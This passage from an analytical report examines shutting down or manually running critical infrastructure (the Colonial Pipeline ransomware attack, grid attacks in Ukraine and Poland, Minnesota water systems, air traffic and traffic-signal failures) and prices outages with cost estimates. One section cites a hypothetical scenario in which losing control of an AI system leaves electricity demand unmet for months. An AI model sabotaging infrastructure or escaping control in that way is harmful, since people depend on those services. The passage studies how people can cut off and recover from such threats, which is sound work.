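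Colonial did not need all its business systems, however. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May but did not get seven finance systems back until the week of the Senate hearing in June. On 18 May, the system customers use to reserve space and track their fuel failed again. Bloomberg News' *Colonial Pipeline’s computer network temporarily goes dark* (2021) reported that deliveries continued, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted the company as saying that it was still delivering fuel already ordered. That system was down for less than a day, so the incident shows only that Colonial could manage a short failure. After a week without new orders, the company might not have known where to send the fuel.

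A company that cannot bill its customers has a financial reason to stop deliveries, even when the public badly needs them. If Colonial kept the pipeline closed partly because it could not bill, the government could perhaps have reduced the shortage by guaranteeing payment.

### The cost of five and a half days

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 7 May | Colonial stops the pipeline, then runs some local lines by hand. In the evening it decides to negotiate with the attackers |
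| Saturday 8 May | Colonial pays the ransom |
| By Monday 10 May | The federal government issues an emergency declaration to help move fuel by road |
| Wednesday 12 May | In the evening, Colonial begins returning all its lines to service |
| Tuesday 18 May | The customers' scheduling system fails for part of the day, but fuel keeps flowing |
| Week of 7 June | The Justice Department announces that it has recovered most of the bitcoins, and Colonial restores seven finance systems |

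At the usual rate, the pipeline would have moved about 550 million gallons during the shutdown. Workers moved some fuel by operating small parts of the system by hand. The government let tanker drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads, but lorries could replace only a fraction of the pipeline's normal flow.

Customers ran short within those five days. Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues at the pumps. Senator Josh Hawley said that nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out. The stations probably emptied faster than they would have under ordinary demand, because people who feared a long shortage bought more than they needed. A credible restart date might have reduced the panic, but Colonial could not give one while it was still finding out what the attackers had damaged.

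The shutdown's effect on prices is harder to separate from other causes. The House Oversight Committee wrote that the attack had driven petrol prices to their highest level in six and a half years, but a comparison with past prices does not show what drivers would have paid if the pipeline had kept running. A better estimate would compare price changes in areas that depended on Colonial with changes in similar areas that did not.

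Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. Blount said he paid because he wanted every available tool for restarting the pipeline. The company turned out to have good backups, but its specialists needed days to check them. The shutdown strengthened the criminals' position because each day without fuel made it harder for Colonial to wait and see whether the backups would be enough. The decryption tool the criminals supplied worked imperfectly. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins, about 85%, but MeriTalk reported that they were worth only $2.3 million by then because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

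Restarting the pipeline was much slower than stopping it. While the OT was "not visible", as Blount put it, employees read gauges along the route and reported the figures by hand. They kept the lines under pressure so that pumping could resume sooner. They also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline, because at first they could not rule out a physical attack. Some of these workers had learned the jobs before computers took over. Blount told the senators that most of that generation had retired or soon would, so the same fallback may be weaker in a future attack.

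### Was stopping the right decision?

Stopping was reasonable given the information available at six that morning. The staff knew that criminals were inside the company's network, but not what they wanted or whether they could reach the pipeline's controls. A few hours without pumping would probably have done little harm, because customers could draw on fuel already in storage. If the pipeline had kept running, an intruder might have taken control of it.

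The case for keeping the pipeline closed until Wednesday is less clear. By the decision rule given earlier, a one percent chance of harm justifies a cut only if the loss it prevents is more than 100 times the loss it causes, even when the cut is certain to work. A stop of a few hours could easily meet that test. As the shortage grew, the shutdown caused more loss, and the same one percent chance became a weaker justification. Blount published no estimate of either loss. When a senator asked whether the company's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy, Blount said that Colonial had not approached it that way.

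Later evidence made the original fear seem less likely to be correct. By June, Mandiant, the security company Colonial had hired to investigate, had not confirmed any sign of the attackers in the OT. Blount said that DarkSide did not typically attack such systems. He told the House committee that the response had stopped the malicious software from spreading. The evidence is equally consistent with that claim and with an attack that would never have reached the OT. The attackers had been inside Colonial's network for eight days before the shutdown, which somewhat supports the second possibility.

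Colonial's experience is good evidence that people will cut off a vital service when someone on duty has clear authority and a strong reason to fear the worst. Not knowing more about the attack made the decision easier, and with a clearer view of it, the supervisor might have isolated the OT or waited. The case is weaker evidence about how people would respond to a danger with no obvious signs, or in a company where only senior managers can order a shutdown.

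### A proposed fine and new security rules

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, the federal pipeline safety regulator, later sought to fine Colonial nearly $1 million. It alleged that the company had not prepared properly to restart the pipeline and operate it manually, and that this had worsened the shortage, according to E&E News' *Colonial fights charges of ‘ad hoc’ response to pipeline hack*. One of the agency's lawyers called Colonial's arrangements for communicating during a shutdown a "bare-bones plan". Colonial's lawyer denied that the company was unprepared.

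The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that the penalty could discourage operators from shutting down during an attack. It also pointed out that the regulator had not said whether Colonial should have kept pumping. The objection has some force, because a supervisor who expects a fine after a difficult restart may hesitate to stop. But the fine was for poor preparation, not for the stop itself, and operators can prepare by rehearsing manual operation.

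The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, had offered Colonial a voluntary cybersecurity review before the attack. Colonial postponed it, citing COVID-19 and an office move. Blount doubted that the review would have found the forgotten VPN profile.

Three weeks after the attack, TSA introduced compulsory rules for operators whose pipelines it had designated as critical. *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), which took effect on 28 May, required them to report cyberattacks, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's recommendations. A second directive in July required a range of measures to prevent disruption, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). The Record reported that operators objected to the new requirements and that TSA revised them to allow more flexibility.

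The second directive matters more for keeping fuel moving. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), its 2025 version requires operators to identify their critical systems and adopt *network segmentation*, which means putting barriers between parts of a network. Colonial hired Dragos, among other security firms, after the attack, and Blount said he wanted its help to separate the company's OT more effectively.

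These directives are temporary. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) replaced an earlier version in July 2024 and, according to DHS (2025), extended the requirements for another year. The 2025 version took effect on 3 May 2025. If it also lasted about a year, the requirements still bind pipeline operators in October 2026 only if TSA has renewed or replaced it.

Network segmentation addresses the fear that made Colonial stop pumping, but not all the reasons the pipeline stayed closed. An operator with well-separated networks still has to know whose fuel is in the pipe and where to send it. It may also have to remove services that its IT and OT share, as the CI Fortify plan envisages. A printed delivery schedule and a way to record flows by hand might therefore help keep fuel moving as much as a better firewall would.

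## Running electricity and water by hand

Colonial Pipeline considered running its whole system by hand in 2021 and decided repairing its computers would be quicker. Three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, which deliver power from the national high-voltage grid to homes and businesses, faced a similar problem in December 2015. Their crews restored power by hand within hours.

On the afternoon of 23 December, attackers took over the companies' control systems and opened circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect power lines. About 225,000 customers lost power. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency account based on interviews with company staff, the three attacks took place within 30 minutes of each other, and several people operated the breakers remotely. The US government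 later attributed the attacks to the Russian state.

### Restoring power in Ukraine

The attackers tried to stop the companies from reclosing the breakers remotely. They erased computer files, disabled the devices that linked substations to the control centres, and scheduled the backup power supplies to disconnect. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report outages.

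Crews therefore went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, put the whole outage at less than 10 hours. It considered the impact relatively low because only 225,000 customers lost power in a country of more than 40 million people. That comparison somewhat understates the effect, because one customer is usually a whole household or business.

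The companies restored power to their customers long before their control systems were fully working again. On 25 February 2016, nine weeks after the attack, CISA reported that all three were still running "under constrained operations". During those weeks, dispatchers might have had to send a crew to fix faults they would normally have fixed remotely.

The Ukrainian case is strong evidence that people can run a distribution network without its computers, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would choose to give up its computers, because the attackers had already made many of them useless. E-ISAC and SANS wanted operators to be able to make that choice. They advised companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating their control systems from other networks, and to be ready to switch off sections of the control network and work manually. They also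 thought the same attack methods would work in other countries.

### Polish wind farms that kept generating

Ten years later, attackers caused similar damage to control equipment in Poland, but no customers lost power. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes most of these attacks.

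The attackers damaged equipment in the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. The grid operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. A wind turbine has its own controller, which can usually keep it running without new instructions.

CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but calculated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. A site that keeps generating is not necessarily safe. In two cases the attackers disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect the affected equipment.

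The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers, and its security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That may fairly describe the danger to the plant's customers, but CERT Polska's calculation about the wind and solar farms does not suggest that the national grid nearly collapsed.

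The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, briefly stopped generating. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers halted the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system at about 7 a.m. and changed the passwords to lock staff out. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake.

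The staff started repairs at about 7:30 anyway. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff had good backups and did not need to know the cause to use them. But the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and might have stopped the turbine again. The resets also erased logs that investigators later wanted.

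The attackers bypassed this plant's main firewall by entering through a private mobile data network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. They had reached that network from a wind farm they had already broken into. Unplugging the plant's internet connection would have left that route open. To isolate a plant, its staff need a list of every connection, including those that another company manages. They would need that list before trying to isolate the plant for as long as the three months in the CI Fortify plan.

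### Water towers and a staff of two

Attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, as FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack* reported. US intelligence officials suspected Iran but had not reached a firm conclusion by early August.

In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that the town temporarily had only the water in its tower and asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours. A full tower gives operators time to find the problem. One holding 150,000 gallons (an invented figure) would supply Braham for about 21 hours if each resident used 100 gallons a day.

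After a plant operator noticed the problem, the town, which has a two-person public works department, disconnected the plant from the internet and the staff ran it by hand, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The mayor said that nobody could change anything at the plant without being "physically there inside the plant".

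Unlike the Ukrainian companies, Braham disconnected deliberately, and it did so after the worst had passed. The decision was fairly easy because isolation took up staff time but did not interrupt the water supply. A town whose pumps needed a remote connection to run would have had a stronger reason to reconnect quickly.

Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, had more equipment to look after. CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) reported that 14 lift stations, which pump wastewater uphill, went offline at about 12:30 a.m. on the Monday, and that two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. The City of Plymouth said that its crews kept the system running until they restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, and that water levels and quality were not affected.

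Other places fared worse, with the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency warning of lost pressure and flooding at some water systems. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly an attack affected a system. Alec Davison of WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, said that attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026)).

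Braham's operator could see that the plant had stopped. A worse attack might leave it running while the screens showed false readings. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer that operators may see normal displays and no alarms while a process becomes unsafe. Someone would then have to discover the danger from a gauge or water sample independent of the control system. This is a more literal form of Wiener's problem of missing feedback, because everything on the operator's screen may be wrong.

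### What manual operation requires

To run a system by hand, people need equipment they can operate on site. A breaker needs a handle or a local control panel, and a pump needs a switch that bypasses the computer. The crew also needs keys, instruments they can trust, and drawings and instructions on paper. Closing a breaker onto a damaged line can cause a second failure or an injury, so someone usually has to confirm which equipment is live at each step.

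Staffing gets harder the longer the cut lasts. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Braham has two people to do everything. Keeping one person at each of the 30 substations that Kyivoblenergo lost would take at least 126 people. During a short outage, far fewer people can cover the sites by driving between them, but then each new fault has to wait for a crew to arrive.

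Travel takes longer in a blackout, partly because traffic signals lose power. The crews also need to talk to the control room, but mobile phone masts often have batteries that last only a few hours, and internet telephones stop working when the router has no electricity. Radios or satellite phones with their own power let crews communicate without relying on the electricity supply they are trying to restore. They would also have helped in Ukraine, where the attackers jammed a telephone service without damaging it.

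Automation gradually removes these fallbacks. A company that controls its substations remotely doesn't need staff near each of them, and many of the Polish substations normally have nobody on site. When equipment wears out, the replacement may have no hand controls because nobody has used them for years. Workers who once operated the equipment by hand retire, as most of Colonial's had. Those who remain get little practice and take over only when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest.

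Automation can still be worthwhile, because remote control lets a dispatcher restore power in minutes after an ordinary storm, and storms are much more common than attacks like the one in Ukraine. But a manager who counts only the wages that automation saves will overestimate the benefit, because the company also gives up some of its ability to disconnect from the network. It can keep part of that ability by holding regular drills and leaving the hand controls in place. These cost money every year and may never prove useful, so a company under budget pressure will be tempted to drop them.

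### Why a large grid needs automatic control

The Ukrainian crews reconnected customers to a national grid that was still working. Running the national grid by hand would be a different task, because its operators must match supply and demand every second. Water utilities can store water in towers, but a grid stores very little electricity compared with what its customers use. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs help, though they also need controllers that react quickly.

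The grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand match. In Europe, generators turn in step to produce alternating current at 50 hertz, or cycles per second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Their spinning parts hold some energy, which limits how fast this happens. In the first moments, the frequency falls each second by about

*f* × *D* / (2 × *E*),

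where *f* is the normal frequency, *D* is the shortfall in supply and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines.

If a grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy falls 1.5 gigawatts short of demand, about the output of a large power station, its frequency drops by 50 × 1.5 / 240, or about 0.3 hertz, every second. These round figures are roughly right for Great Britain, where automatic relays start disconnecting customers at 48.8 hertz to save the rest of the grid. Without any other response, the relays would act after about four seconds, too soon for control room staff to coordinate a response by telephone.

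In practice, the governors at many power stations act first. A governor is a device that senses the frequency and adjusts the station's output. Neither governors nor the relays need a network connection. The control centre's computers decide which stations should run over the following minutes and hours.

A grid could therefore probably survive for a while without its central computers, as long as the automatic equipment at each site still worked. Operators could telephone instructions to the largest power stations, as they did before computers. They would keep more stations running in reserve and might disconnect some customers to leave a wider margin. But they could not telephone thousands of wind farms, solar farms and batteries. Poland's operators coped when they lost contact with about 30 farms, but they might have been in serious trouble if they had lost contact with most of the country's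 generators.

### Starting a grid from nothing

If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid can go dead. Restoring it is called a *black start*. The difficulty is that most large power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. A few, such as some hydroelectric plants and gas turbines with batteries or diesel engines, can start on their own. The usual procedure is as follows:

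1. Operators open breakers to divide the dead grid into sections.
2. A station that can start on its own begins generating.
3. Operators connect it to a larger station nearby, which uses the power to start.
4. They add customers in small blocks, waiting each time for the frequency and voltage to settle.
5. They build several of these powered islands, match their frequencies and join them together.

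Reconnecting each block of customers is risky, because refrigerators, heaters and pumps that have been off for hours all start at once and draw more power than usual. If the block is too large, the island collapses and the operators have to start again. They also have limited time, since the batteries that run a substation's controls may last only hours.

Spain and Portugal had to carry out a black start after nearly all of their mainland grid failed within seconds on 28 April 2025. Investigators did not attribute the failure to a cyberattack. Spain's operator needed more than 15 hours to restore its high-voltage network, even with working control systems, hydroelectric plants, and power from France and Morocco. After an attack like the Ukrainian one, an operator might have no remote controls and be unable to trust that a breaker would stay closed.

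It might also have to restart the computers from nothing. E-ISAC and SANS call this a "cyber blackstart", in which technicians rebuild the control system on blank machines from saved copies of its basic settings. Each kind of restart can delay the other, because the technicians need electricity and the grid operators need the computers.

Switching off a whole grid is therefore a poor way to deal with dangerous software inside it. Operators would normally do better to isolate the control systems and keep the grid running, even if that meant leaving some customers without power.

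### Putting a price on lost electricity

The *value of lost load* is the cost that economists assign to each unit of electricity that customers want but don't receive. They usually state it per megawatt-hour (MWh), roughly what 3,000 British homes use in an hour. They can estimate it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid a power cut, or by dividing the value of what businesses produce by the electricity they use. Both methods usually give a figure many times the price of electricity, because a shop that loses a few dollars' worth of power may lose a day's trade.

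The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses economic damage to compare possible outcomes of losing control of an AI system. Its electricity scenario is hypothetical, unlike the attacks in Ukraine, which people carried out. In the scenario, 5–15% of demand goes unmet for three months, and the playbook values each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000–15,000.

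Great Britain, for example, has an average electricity demand of about 30 gigawatts. Over 90 days, its customers would normally use 30,000 megawatts × 24 hours × 90 days, or 64.8 million MWh.

| Share of demand unmet | Electricity not delivered | Cost at $10,000 per MWh | Cost at $15,000 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.24 million MWh | $32 billion | $49 billion |
| 15% | 9.72 million MWh | $97 billion | $146 billion |

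The estimate is enormous even at the low end, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the shortage lasts three months. If crews restored full supply in a week, the range would be about $2.5–11 billion. Ukraine's companies restored supply within a day. A three-month shortage would probably require physical damage to equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers, or a control system that operators needed but couldn't trust.

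The calculation also leaves out how the shortage is distributed. If the operators spread a 5% shortage evenly, every customer would lose power for about 72 minutes a day. People would hate this but could plan around it, and factories could move their working hours. If the same shortage fell on one region, more than three million people might have no electricity for three months. The missing megawatt-hours and the estimated cost would be the same, but many people in that region would have to leave and some would die.

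A single price per megawatt-hour is also doubtful because the cost of each lost megawatt-hour depends on how large and long the outage is. At $10,000–15,000, all the electricity Great Britain uses in three months would be worth $650–970 billion. Britain's economy produces roughly $1 trillion in that time, so the estimate comes close to assuming that losing 5% of electricity costs 5% of economic output. That is probably too high for a small, well-managed shortage, in which people give up the least important uses first. It is surely too low for a long total blackout, which would also stop the water, fuel and telephone systems and do lasting damage.

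The figures give the size of a loss but not its likelihood, which Stix and colleagues deliberately do not estimate for any scenario. In the decision rule given earlier, their scenario can therefore supply *L*, the loss that a cut might prevent, but not *p*.

Suppose operators could prevent the three-month shortage for certain by blacking out all of Great Britain for 12 hours, leaving 360,000 MWh undelivered. If the disputed price per MWh is the same for the blackout and the shortage, it cancels out when the two are compared. The blackout would then be worthwhile if the chance of the shortage exceeded about 11% (360,000 divided by 3.24 million) in the mild version, or about 4% in the severe one.

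Those thresholds are probably too low, because a total blackout does more harm per megawatt-hour than a shared shortage, and the black start might fail. Isolating the control systems and sending crews to the substations would make the thresholds much lower. If that left 2% of demand unmet for two days, 28,800 MWh would go undelivered, and the threshold in the mild version would fall below 1%. But a company can choose this less harmful option only if it still employs enough people who know how to work the breakers.

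## Traffic control without its network

Switching off an electricity grid harms customers almost at once, but most air travel can wait a day or two. The United States stopped nearly all its air travel on the morning of 11 September 2001.

### Landing 4,500 aircraft

Hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. At about 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. At 9:42 staff at its command centre in Virginia learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the centre's national operations manager, then ordered every FAA facility to tell all aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

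About 4,500 aircraft were flying at the time. By about 12:15 no civilian flights remained over the mainland, so on average about 30 aircraft a minute had landed or left.

It was Sliney's first day in the job. Federal law gives the FAA control over the use of American airspace, so the agency could legally close it, but nobody had ordered that before. According to *Ben Sliney*, a Wikipedia biography, he decided on his own initiative. The procedure for getting military help with a hijacked aircraft was much slower. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, a request went from the controller through supervisors and FAA headquarters to the Pentagon's command centre, which then had to seek approval from the defence secretary's office. Like the supervisor at Colonial Pipeline, Sliney could act quickly because he was on duty and did not wait for approval from above.

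The order came too late to stop the three airliners that had already hit their targets. The hijackers of the fourth ignored it, and their aircraft crashed after passengers fought back. An order to land cannot force hijackers to comply, but it makes any aircraft that stays in the air easier to spot. Nobody has shown that the order prevented a fifth hijacking, but Sliney could not have known that morning how many hijackings there would be.

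Airlines resumed limited service on 13 September. Canada had taken in more than 200 diverted flights, and travellers were stranded across the continent. Within two weeks Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation. That sum is a poor measure of the closure's cost, because it also covered bookings lost afterwards, when many people were afraid to fly, and left out the losses of passengers and other businesses.

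The closure worked because the FAA stopped the flights but kept the control system running. Controllers could still see the aircraft on radar, talk to the pilots by radio and direct them to runways with room. If an attacker had disabled the radar and radio first, the same order would have been far more dangerous to carry out.

### The notice system failure of 2023

A mistake caused the next nationwide stop to departures, on 11 January 2023. American pilots must check for notices about hazards such as closed runways and broken lights before they take off. The FAA (2023) reported that contractors accidentally deleted files while synchronising the live database of notices with its backup, and it found no evidence of an attack.

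Restarting the NOTAM system did not end the outage, so the FAA halted domestic departures from 7:30 to 9:00 a.m., according to FedScoop's *Federal Aviation Administration says NOTAMS outage was caused by contracting personnel*. Claims Journal's *FAA Says ‘Unintentionally Deleted Files’ Prompted Computer Outage* (2023) reported that the failure disrupted more than 11,000 flights. Aircraft already in the air could continue because controllers still had radar and could warn pilots of new hazards by radio.

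### The flight plan that stopped Britain's computers

On 28 August 2023, a computer system failed at NERL, the company that controls aircraft flying over the UK. Controllers use the system to know which flights to expect. An independent panel described the failure in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator.

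An airline's flight plan lists the points an aircraft will pass on its route. One plan that day, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, stopped the system as follows:

1. The European flight-planning service added extra points to the airline's plan and sent it to Britain.
2. NERL's computer looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It could accept only a point that was also in the airline's original plan.
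3. It rejected two candidates because the European service had added them, and moved on to Deauville in France, which has the code DVL.
4. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
5. The flight therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The computer treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself.

The backup computer took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against broken equipment, but it ran the same software. NERL had required the program to handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left out part of the necessary logic. The program had processed more than 15 million plans before one exposed the fault.

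Disconnecting was a fail-safe, because false information on a controller's screen can be more dangerous than missing information, and the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. Controllers still had aircraft to handle and had stored data for the next four hours of flights, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, while the computer processed about 800 in a busy hour. They spent most of that capacity on updates for flights already in the air, and NERL asked Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, to limit departures.

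| Time on 28 August | Flights allowed through UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 an hour |
| 12:20 | 60 an hour |
| 13:00 | 30 an hour |
| 15:24 | NERL begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | No limits |

The panel heard of no safety incidents caused directly by the failure, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people, often for several days. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75–100 million.

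Restarting was difficult because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and disconnected. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home. He or she needed an hour and a half to arrive. NERL did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

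NERL told the panel that 200 more staff, costing £10.75 million a year, could type in enough data to replace 80% of the computer's capacity during the seven busiest months. On cost alone, hiring them would be worthwhile only if it prevented a failure of this size at least once every seven to nine years. NERL also expected so much typing to produce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that a full manual fallback was not justified, but recommended looking for ways to delay or reduce flight limits, matching engineers' shifts to traffic, and reviewing how NERL tests software. It also asked NERL to explain which of its systems have backups that run different software.

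### Ninety seconds without radar at Newark

On 28 April 2025, the controllers guiding aircraft into Newark, one of New York's main airports, lost radar and radio for about 90 seconds and could neither see the aircraft nor speak to them. The FAA had moved the controllers' work from Long Island to Philadelphia in July 2024 to relieve a staff shortage. FLYING's *Newark Airport Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage* explained that Newark's radar data still went through Long Island first. The move had therefore made the controllers dependent on a long data line.

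A burnt copper wire broke the main connection. An FAA official told the Senate that the backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", according to Bloomberg's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). Both links failed again for about 90 seconds on 9 May, shortly before 4 a.m.

Aircraft below 10,000 feet generally fly at no more than 250 knots, a speed that covers about 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds. Controllers near an airport commonly keep aircraft at the same height at least 3 nautical miles apart. During the outage, an aircraft could therefore have flown twice that distance without anyone on the ground able to warn its pilot.

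The consequences lasted much longer than the outage. Some controllers took trauma leave, and the resulting staff shortage contributed to delays and a reduced schedule, according to AIN's *Newark ATC Failures Led to Need for Controller Trauma Leave, FAA Says* (2025).

### Why an aircraft cannot be switched off

Holding an aircraft at the gate is safe and only delays its passengers, but an aircraft in the air must keep flying until it reaches a runway, and its fuel limits how long it can wait. A *ground stop*, which keeps aircraft at their departure airports, therefore reduces the number of new flights but leaves controllers with everything already in the air. Britain's restrictions also did not apply to flights from airports outside Europe and its neighbouring regions, so those flights could still take off.

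Controllers who lose radar but keep their radios can leave much more room between aircraft and ask pilots to report their positions. A common rule is ten minutes between two aircraft on the same route at the same height. At 480 knots that is 80 nautical miles, compared with about 5 under radar. This is safe, but each route carries far fewer flights.

If the radio fails as well, pilots follow standard rules based on their last instructions. Airliners also carry collision-avoidance equipment that communicates directly with nearby aircraft, so it keeps working when the ground network fails. These measures give aircraft time to land, but they cannot support a normal day's traffic.

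The same distinction applies outside aviation. A lift can usually stop between floors without hurting anyone, but a ventilator has to keep delivering breaths. A nuclear reactor needs both kinds of protection, because operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds but must keep cooling the fuel afterwards. A kill switch for such a system has to start a controlled shutdown, and whatever carries out the shutdown has to keep working until it is finished.

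### Replacing American air traffic equipment

The Newark failures increased pressure on the FAA to replace its old equipment. FLYING's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace* cited a Government Accountability Office finding that about three-quarters of the country's air traffic systems were wholly or partly unsustainable. In July 2025 the FAA replaced the copper connection to Philadelphia with fibre, and Congress provided $12.5 billion for wider modernisation.

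New cables did not solve the staff shortage. The FAA was about 3,500 controllers short in 2025, according to Shepardson of Reuters, and it let airlines fly fewer flights than their usual minimum at New York's crowded airports until October 2026.

In March 2026 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2026), which audits the transport department, told Congress that the department still had to plan and oversee large-scale modernisation and deal with long-standing cybersecurity problems. FedScoop reported that the office's auditors also examined the FAA's 45 high-impact computer systems and found outdated standards, poor documentation and vulnerabilities that the FAA had not tracked.

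### How a traffic signal fails

Cars, unlike aircraft, can stop almost anywhere, and traffic signals are designed around this. In a typical American signal cabinet, a controller determines which lamps light, and a separate device, the *conflict monitor*, measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. It can therefore detect a dangerous combination of lights even when the controller's software is wrong.

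A technician programs the monitor with a list of the movements that may have a green light together, such as the two directions of the same street. If the monitor detects conflicting green lights for about half a second, it switches the lamps to a simple flashing circuit. Usually every driver then sees flashing red, which means stop, then go when the way is clear. The signal keeps flashing until a technician resets it.

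A traffic signal that loses its connection to the city's traffic centre can normally keep running on its own clock and stored timings. Neighbouring signals may gradually fall out of step, so drivers stop at more red lights, but the junctions remain safe. If an intruder got into the traffic centre, a city could therefore isolate its signals with little disruption, at least for the first few days.

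Flashing red signals need electricity, so they go dark in a power cut unless the cabinet has a battery, which may last a few hours. California drivers must treat a dark signal as a stop sign in every direction. This is reasonably safe when traffic is light, but the junction can handle far fewer cars.

The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, uses a base rate of 1,900 cars an hour for one lane with a continuous green light. If a junction has one lane on each of its four approaches, and each approach has a green light 45% of the time, then each can carry 1,900 × 0.45 = 855 cars an hour, and the whole junction can carry 3,420.

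Suppose the signal goes dark, drivers take turns, and one car leaves each approach every ten seconds. That is 360 cars an hour from each approach, or 1,440 in all, so the junction has lost 58% of its capacity. If 2,400 cars an hour keep arriving, 960 of them cannot get through. After an hour, each approach has a queue of 240 cars, which is about 1.7 kilometres long at 7 metres per car. In a city, the queue would block other junctions well before then.

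### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic signals went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at some of them.

Waymo designs its self-driving cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. But a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and wait for an answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported few problems in the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stayed where they were. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

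Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave a more favourable figure, reporting that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes by the 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some accounts, including one by the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently by counting stops as cars. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, but its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

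Even a few stopped cars could do serious harm. SFCTA said Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

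Stopping to request help works badly as a fail-safe state when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, though it is sensible for one car on a quiet street. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. If all the operators were on duty and each request took one minute to answer (an invented figure), they could keep up only while each car requested help less than about once every 43 minutes. A car driving through a blackout may reach another dark traffic signal within minutes.

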